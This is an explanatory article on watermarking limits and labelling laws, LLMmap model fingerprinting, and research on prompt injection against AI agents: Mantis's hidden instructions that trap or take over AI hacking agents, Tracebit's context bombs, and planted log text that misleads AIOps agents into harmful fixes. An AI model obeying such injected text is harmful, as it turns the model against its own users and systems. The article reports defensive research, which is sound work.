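Defenders of weak watermarks mostly accept that a determined person can remove them. Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024) argued in *SoK*, a survey of the field, that even a watermark with no resistance to editing is useful, because most users probably won't try to remove it. They are especially unlikely to try when detection does them no harm. For example, someone who posts an AI-generated picture for fun has no reason to care whether a company later leaves it out of a training set.

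A student who is cheating has a reason to remove a watermark, but doing so takes effort, and some students won't bother. Ateniese and his coauthors had conceded this, and Barak repeated it in his talk, but Edelman and colleagues added that most settings with a real adversary need a strong watermark.

Watermarks also have an advantage over detectors that look for the typical style of AI writing. Zhao and colleagues noted that these detectors rarely get their error rates below one in 1,000 and can't guarantee a false positive rate on unfamiliar kinds of text. A watermark's designer can prove a limit on false positives that holds for any text written without the key. For a student accused of using AI, that guarantee matters more than how well the watermark survives editing.

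More robustness can also make a watermark easier to abuse. If a mark survives small edits, someone can change a few words of a harmless answer to make it offensive, then use the mark to blame the company behind the model. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommended a robust test for detecting AI content and a separate strict test, which fails after any change, for proving that a model produced that exact text.

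### A numerical limit for coded watermarks

The numerical limit that Francati and colleagues derived applies to watermarks built on pseudorandom codes, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn introduced. An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it after some symbols have changed. A pseudorandom code is an error-correcting code whose encoded messages, called codewords, look random to anyone without the key. A model can therefore use a codeword in place of its usual random choices without visibly changing the output.

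Francati and colleagues reduced the problem to two requirements. The detector should almost never flag a string chosen without knowing the key, and it should almost always flag a codeword, even after someone changes up to a certain fraction of its symbols.

Now suppose an attacker replaces every symbol with a random one from an alphabet of $q$ symbols. Each new symbol happens to match the old one with probability $1/q$, so on average he changes a fraction

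$$\alpha^* = 1-\frac{1}{q}$$

of them. The result is simply a random string, with no trace of the codeword. A detector that flagged it would have to flag random strings in general, which violates the first requirement. So no detector can meet both requirements once the attacker may change slightly more than this fraction.

With bits, $q=2$ and the limit is one half. Randomly replacing every bit in a 1,000-bit codeword changes about 500 of them. With four symbols, such as the letters of DNA, a quarter of the replacements match the original by chance, so the limit is three quarters, or about 750 changes in 1,000.

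The team also showed that a detector can get arbitrarily close to the limit if the codeword is long enough. Their secret key is the codeword, and the detector counts how many symbols of a candidate differ from it. Suppose it flags any 1,000-bit string with at most 450 differences. It will catch an attacker who flips 400 bits, while a random string has about 500 differences and triggers the detector less than once in 1,000 tries. With four possible symbols instead of two, a cut-off of 675 would catch an attacker who changed 600.

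Accepting more false alarms doesn't help much. A detector that flags 10% of unmarked strings will flag only about 10% of the randomised codewords and miss the rest. The 2023 theorem sets the same limit, also because the attacker's output no longer depends on the key.

The impossibility half of this result is less surprising than it sounds, because the attacker in the proof replaces the codeword with noise. Zhao and colleagues had observed that no watermark with few false positives can survive a process that ignores its input. The proof also doesn't require the attacker to preserve quality. If each token counts as a symbol and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the limit is 99.998% of tokens, and a text with that many random replacements would be gibberish. The limit matters mainly when a watermark depends on bits that an ordinary edit can scramble without visible damage.

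Francati and colleagues stated that their result applies to changes made to each symbol independently, and to watermarks whose robustness comes from this kind of coding layer. They suggested that doing better would require marking the meaning or structure of the content.

### The crop-and-resize test

To see whether the limit matters in practice, the team attacked an image watermark by Sam Gunn, Xuandong Zhao and Dawn Song. It works with Stable Diffusion, which produces a compressed grid of 16,384 numbers and turns it into a picture. The watermark sets the plus and minus signs of those numbers according to a codeword. To check a picture, the software estimates the original numbers, reads their signs, and tries to correct the errors. About 10% of the signs come out wrong even in an unedited picture.

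Most edits did surprisingly little to the watermark. It survived noise, blur and colour adjustments, which never produced more than 26% wrong signs, and heavy JPEG compression, which produced 32% and visibly damaged the picture.

Then the team cropped 15 pixels from each side of a 512-by-512-pixel picture and enlarged the rest to the original size. The result looked almost identical, but about half the signs were wrong. In one example, 48.07% were wrong before error correction and 48.96% after. In more than 1,000 trials, the decoder never recovered the codeword.

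This is a serious weakness, since people often crop and resize pictures without meaning to remove a watermark. It is less clear whether it demonstrates the theoretical limit. When the team cropped the picture and filled the border with black, keeping everything else in place, only 16.7% of the signs were wrong. When they shrank the picture and enlarged it again, 12.1% were wrong. So the damage seems to come from moving the picture onto a different grid, which may displace the signs without destroying them. A detector that tried several small crops and scales might realign them, but the team did not report testing one.

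They also measured the decoder, which recovers the whole codeword, and acknowledged that the scheme's detector, which only decides whether a mark is present, is more reliable. They wrote that detection failed completely, but the error rates they gave were for the decoder.

### What the laws ask for

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format. The law firm Lewis Silkin reports in *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) that the duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market. Content in circulation before August doesn't need a mark, according to the law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

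The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, drafted by independent experts, offers providers a voluntary way to comply. The law firm PLMJ lists its main techniques as signed, time-stamped metadata and an imperceptible watermark that is "difficult to remove from the content". A single technique is enough only in certain cases, such as a system built into a physical product. Keeping logs or fingerprints of outputs is not enough on its own. Freshfields, another law firm, reports that an earlier draft required audio, images and video to carry a watermark that anyone could read, and that the final version made this one option among several.

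"Difficult to remove" is as vague here as it was in the 2023 US executive order. If it meant that nobody could remove the mark without spoiling the text, the theorem would suggest that providers can't comply. At least one major provider has treated a weak watermark as sufficient. Anthropic says in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) that it adopted a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text to comply with the Act. A secret key and the preceding few words determine the random choice among suitable next words. Anthropic acknowledges that light editing probably won't remove the mark completely, but a full rewrite will.

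For supported files such as PNG images, Anthropic also attaches signed metadata in an industry format called C2PA. The signature makes the label hard to forge but doesn't stop anyone from deleting it. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, re-saving a file or taking a screenshot can remove the label.

Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, pointed out that the mark can also flag text that Claude only proofread, which the Act exempts. Anthropic says light proofreading may leave too little of a signal to detect. A flag on proofread text could mislead a teacher who takes the mark as proof of authorship, though it wouldn't count as a false positive in the cryptographic sense, because the corrections depend on the key.

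California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. As Zhao and colleagues summarised it in 2024, providers must embed a hidden disclosure in such content and offer the public a free-standing tool that can detect it. A public detector is useful to readers, but an attacker can also use it to know when to stop. In the Los Angeles experiments on text, the watermark score dropped below the threshold at some point in 36% of attacks, but ended below it in only 26%. An attacker who could run the detector would have stopped while the score was below the threshold. Anthropic currently limits its text detector to approved organisations, including regulators, fact-checkers and educational institutions.

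China's 2022 rules on "deep synthesis", as Zhao and colleagues describe them, instead require noticeable labels on content that might confuse or mislead the public. Ordinary viewers can then tell what they are looking at without a detector, but people can often remove a visible mark with skill or automatic tools.

In 2025, Ateniese and the rest of Francati's team called watermarking "one of the most promising strategies" for telling AI content from human work, and he and his co-authors have not argued that labelling laws are pointless. Edelman, Zhang and Barak gave the most direct policy advice in a blog post that Ateniese did not co-write, asking that future regulations be based on realistic assessments of what watermarks can do.

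Aaronson's case for legal mandates doesn't depend on strong watermarks. He wrote that OpenAI had a working version of his scheme but decided not to use it, mostly because it feared losing customers to a rival that didn't watermark. A law that binds every provider would remove that fear, though it would do little about open models that people run on their own computers.

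## Identifying deployed models and turning prompt injection on AI hackers

Companies add watermarks on purpose, but models also have habits that nobody designed, such as how they word a refusal, and these can reveal which model a company has built into its product. Identifying a model this way is called model fingerprinting. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) showed that an outsider with black-box access can often identify the model with eight questions. Dario Pasquini, first author on the split learning attack paper, and Evgenios Kornaropoulos were then Ateniese's colleagues at George Mason. The three also wrote Mantis, a defence against AI hackers, and joined researchers at RSAC Labs in a study of attacks on AI agents that run computer systems.

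### Why the model's identity matters

LLMmap takes its name from Nmap, a program that identifies a computer's operating system from its replies to unusual network messages. Hackers gather such details first because many flaws affect only certain versions. An attacker who learns that a chatbot runs on an open model can download that model and develop an attack on his own copy, with white-box access and without alerting anyone. If the model is proprietary, he can practise through the vendor's interface.

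Pasquini and colleagues tried this on a simulated target, the open-source chat application HuggingChat running Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. LLMmap correctly ranked Phi-3-mini first. The team then used a copy of the model to optimise a prompt injection, which is text placed in a model's input that makes it follow instructions its user did not give. They put the text on a simulated web page, and when the chatbot retrieved it during a search, it promoted an invented cryptocurrency to the user.

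### Choosing the questions

Asking a deployed model "what model are you?" is an unreliable way to identify it. Few models can give their exact version, and some name the wrong company because their developers trained them on another model's output. Phi-3-mini identified itself as GPT-4. The application's owner can also give the model a false name in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message.

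A good question draws different answers from different models, but similar answers from the same model however its owner has set it up. If $d$ measures how far apart two answers are, the team wanted questions $q$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{v,v'}\bigl[d(LLM_v(q),\,LLM_{v'}(q))\bigr]$$

is large, where $v$ and $v'$ are model versions, and

$$\mathbb{E}_{s,s'}\bigl[d(s(LLM_v(q)),\,s'(LLM_v(q)))\bigr]$$

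is small, where $s$ and $s'$ are two set-ups of the same model.

The researchers ran a greedy search over about 50 candidate questions, some handwritten and some generated by ChatGPT, rather than optimising these quantities directly. At each step, they added the question that most improved identification accuracy. The final eight include questions about the size of the training data and its cut-off date, a request for bomb-making instructions, and a greeting that mixes French, English and Spanish. False answers also help identify a model, as long as each model gives different ones. Refusals are especially stable, because a model usually refuses dangerous requests whatever role the system prompt gives it. Three of the questions include a prompt injection that tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions. Adding the injection to a question about the model's creator raised accuracy by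 4%.

### From answers to a fingerprint

LLMmap uses a text-embedding model to turn each question and each answer into a list of 1,024 numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. A small neural network then combines all eight exchanges into the fingerprint, a single list of 384 numbers.

To identify known models, the team trained a version of LLMmap that picks one of 42, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They simulated many applications with different system prompts and different settings for how randomly the model chooses words. Some also fed the model retrieved documents or told it to reason step by step. LLMmap averaged 95.3% accuracy with all eight questions and 90% with the first three, even though none of the 30 system prompts in the test had appeared in training. It did worst on Llama-3-70B, at about 85%, mostly because it confused that model with fine-tuned versions of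 it.

A second version handles models outside the original 42. It keeps a database of fingerprints and returns the nearest match, so a user can add a new model by asking the model the eight questions, without retraining the network. Accuracy was 91% for models the network was trained on and 81% for models added afterwards. All 42 models date from 2024 or earlier, so 81% is the better guide to how the tool would do on current ones. A separate classifier for detecting whether a model was in the database was right 82% of the time on a test where guessing would have scored 50%.

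### Hiding the model

The team also tested a defence that replaced any answer containing the model's name or a typical refusal phrase with a fixed sentence or another model's answer. This cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half, but an attacker who switched to other kinds of question did about as well as before. Even 30 ordinary prompts chosen at random, such as a request for a film recommendation, identified the model about 90% of the time. An owner can't block such questions and still have a useful chatbot. Pasquini and colleagues concluded that fingerprinting is probably unavoidable.

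Fine-tuning blurs the fingerprint. The team compared five modified versions of Llama-3.1-8B with the original, and the one trained on medical data had moved furthest, partly because its answers now named OpenAI as its developer. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested LLMmap on tracing derived models like these back to their parents, a task LLMmap was not built for. It ranked the right parent first for only 5 of 22 models, and in its top three for 11.

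### How Mantis works

An LLM agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line. It plans a step, carries it out, reads the result and plans the next one. A hacking agent therefore has to read whatever the target computer sends back, and the computer's owner can put a prompt injection in that output. In *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) built a defense called Mantis on this idea. The defender doesn't need to know which model the attacker uses or what flaws the defender's own computer has.

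1. Mantis runs a decoy next to the real services. In the main tests this was either a file server that accepts anonymous logins or a web login page with a well-known kind of database flaw.
2. It does nothing until the agent exploits the decoy.
3. It then adds an instruction to the decoy's reply, using formatting codes that hide the text on a person's screen. The agent reads the raw text, so it sees the instruction.
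4. The instruction sends the agent into a trap or gets it to compromise the attacker's own machine.

The team picked textbook flaws because published hacking exercises, which models learn from, are full of them. They found that the injection worked better when it fit the agent's goal. Their instruction congratulates the agent on nearly succeeding and offers a last step, whereas older injections tell the model to ignore its previous instructions.

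The trap is an endless fake file system. Each time the agent opens a folder, Mantis creates more folders inside it, with names that suggest passwords or backups. One listing can contain thousands of folders, and the attacker pays for the model to process them all. In the takeover, the agent downloads and runs a program that gives the defender remote control of the attacker's machine. Agents were more likely to refuse when the instruction itself showed what the program did, so Mantis omits that information from the instruction.

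Pasquini and colleagues treat exploitation of the decoy as a test of hostile intent. This is reasonable for the login page, since hardly anyone bypasses a login through a database flaw by accident. The test is weaker for the file server, because anonymous login is also a normal way to download public files.

### What is behind the "over 95%"

The team tested three hacking agents: PentestGPT (which they modified to run without human help), AutoPenAgent and HackingBuddyGPT. PentestGPT and AutoPenAgent ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and HackingBuddyGPT on GPT-4o only. The targets were three practice machines that the training site Hack The Box rates "very easy", each with a secret string, or flag, for the attacker to capture. The team chose easy machines so that the agents would usually succeed without Mantis. They repeated each combination ten times, with a limit of 30 rounds per attack.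 They counted a success for Mantis only if the agent failed to get the flag and also fell for the trap or the takeover.

Added up by condition, with 150 runs in each row, the results are:

| Condition | Attacker captured the flag | Mantis achieved its aim |
|---|---|---|
| No Mantis | 89% | – |
| File server decoy, takeover | 0% | 99% |
| Web page decoy, takeover | 4% | about 90% |
| File server decoy, endless folders | 3% | 95% |

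The paper reports an overall success rate of 95.4%, although the individual counts average slightly under 95%. The effect is very large by either figure. Mantis failed mainly because the agent failed in its attack on the web page and moved on to a real service, so it never received the injection. This means the agents almost never resisted an injection once they had read it. The test stopped at 30 rounds, so it does not establish the claim that agents explore the folders indefinitely.

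### Hacking back, sandboxes and filters

The takeover would be hard to use outside a laboratory. Breaking into a computer is generally a crime in the US and many other countries, even in response to an attack. Attackers also often work through machines they have already hacked, so the defender might take over another victim's computer. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledged the legal and ethical problems and ran all their tests in isolated environments. They also conceded that a careful attacker would run the agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where a takeover gains the defender little. The endless folders avoid both problems because everything happens on the defender's own machine, but they only waste the attacker's time and money.

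An attacker could also filter out the injections or tell his agent to avoid known decoys, and he can study both because Mantis is open source. The team replied that these workarounds would often bring a human back into the attack, making it slower and more expensive to run at scale.

Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025), in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, tested something close to that reply. Their 15 techniques mostly plant false information, such as a log entry that says all known flaws have been fixed, and only one of them needs prompt injection. They gave a GPT-4o agent various ways to spot the traps. When they warned it about the techniques in its system prompt, only about 1% of the traps worked, but the agent also treated 94% of harmless data as a trap, which made it useless for hacking. Several detectors voting together did better. They let 14% of traps through and wrongly rejected 25% of harmless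 data. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues calculated that ten traps would still catch such an agent with probability

$$1-(1-0.1419)^{10} \approx 0.78.$$

This assumes that each trap has an independent chance of working, but an agent that recognises one trap will probably recognise others like it. Still, the experiment supports the Mantis team's view that caution has a downside for the attacker.

*Cloak, Honey, Trap* reports that its defences protected all 11 test machines, but on four of them the agent never gained initial access even without the defences.

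Ayzenshteyn and colleagues also found that adding prompt injection to their other techniques generally made them less effective, because the models detected the manipulation. This seems to contradict the results of Mantis, which used injection very successfully against the same model, GPT-4o. The wording may explain the difference, because Ayzenshteyn and colleagues' example injection told the model to ignore its previous instructions, a style that Pasquini and colleagues had found less effective.

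### Newer models and context bombs

Mantis's results come from 2024 models. The closest evidence on newer ones comes from Tracebit, a company that sells canaries, which are decoy files and passwords that raise an alarm when someone touches them. For *Context Bombs* (July 2026), Tracebit put a short text inside a decoy password in a test Amazon cloud account. The text, called a context bomb, mentions a forbidden subject so that the model's safety system stops the run, whereas Mantis gives the agent a new instruction. Dangerous biology worked best on Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Politically sensitive topics in Chinese worked best on GLM 5.2, DeepSeek 4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, which Tracebit reached through Chinese providers. Tracebit often added ordinary prompt-injection wording to make the text more effective.

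The share of runs in which the agent gained full administrator rights fell from 57% to 5%. For Opus 4.8 it fell from 93% to zero. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026), Tracebit's announcement of the study, mentions 152 attack runs, which according to the paper include the runs without a bomb. If the runs were split evenly, each model would have about 15 in each condition, enough to establish a drop this large but not to rank the models.

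*Cloak, Honey, Trap* had described the technique a year before Tracebit, which believed it was the first to use such text defensively. The paper's example was a login message containing a question about explosives. A context bomb can work on a model that resists injected instructions, and it doesn't involve breaking into anyone's computer. But it depends on the attacker's model having safety rules. Tracebit had not yet tested it on models with those rules removed, which a serious attacker would have good reason to use.

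In October, Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) reported on 773 runs with seven models. It excluded refusals, so its results depend on deceiving the agent, as Mantis does. The nine techniques included a fake security report that labelled real targets as decoys, and encrypted files that took a long time to crack. Agents achieved at least one of the attacker's objectives in 70 of 71 runs with ordinary canaries alone, compared with 13 of 70 with all nine techniques.

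OpenAI's Astra accounted for 8 of those 13, in only 10 runs. The deception did slow it down, from an average of 9 minutes to 81, and raised the average model bill from $5.55 to $21.77. Tracebit said it had found more capable models harder to deceive. So wasting an attacker's time, as Mantis's endless folders do, still seems to work on a leading model, but stopping such a model is harder. Neither study included an attempt to take over the attacker's machine, so that half of Mantis remains untested on these models.

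### When the defender's own agent reads the attacker's text

Companies increasingly use AI agents to keep their systems running, a practice called AIOps. When an alarm goes off, the agent reads telemetry (logs, performance figures and records of requests), diagnoses the problem, and suggests or carries out a repair. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), again including Ateniese, showed in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* that an outsider can mislead such an agent with access only to the system's public website. The paper appeared at USENIX Security in 2026.

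The attacker sends faulty requests to the website, and the system records them as errors, along with some of the text he sent. That text offers a plausible but false explanation and a harmful remedy, such as going back to an older version of the database software. When he has caused enough errors to set off an alarm, the agent investigates, finds the planted explanation and recommends the older version, which has a known security hole that the attacker can use. Human approval is only a partial safeguard, because the attacker designs the remedy to look like a routine fix.

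According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), the attack succeeded 90% of the time on average against agents using GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. It also got past three defences against prompt injection, including products from Microsoft and Meta. These defences look for text meant to give the model a new task. In this attack, the agent keeps its original task, and the planted text only offers a wrong way to do it.

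Pasquini and colleagues proposed a defence called AIOpsShield, which cleans the telemetry before the agent reads it. Telemetry has a regular structure, and text supplied by users rarely matters for diagnosing a fault, so the software can neutralise that text and keep the rest. In their tests, this blocked the attacks without making the agent perform worse. It could still hide the cause of a fault when a user's input causes it, for example when an odd file name crashes a server.

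The AIOps attack and Mantis both work because an agent has to act on text written by its opponent. If developers made models that reliably treated such text as untrusted, company systems would be safer and Mantis would stop working. Until then, defenders who use AI to study intruders are exposed too. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) describes an AI investigator that examines activity around decoys in cloud accounts. Intruders can choose the names of the files they request, and those names appear word for word in the logs that the investigator reads. An intruder could use the names to put a false account in the investigator's report, or to make the investigator use its tools outside the investigation. The paper proposes a protection against this, but the prototype implements only part of it.
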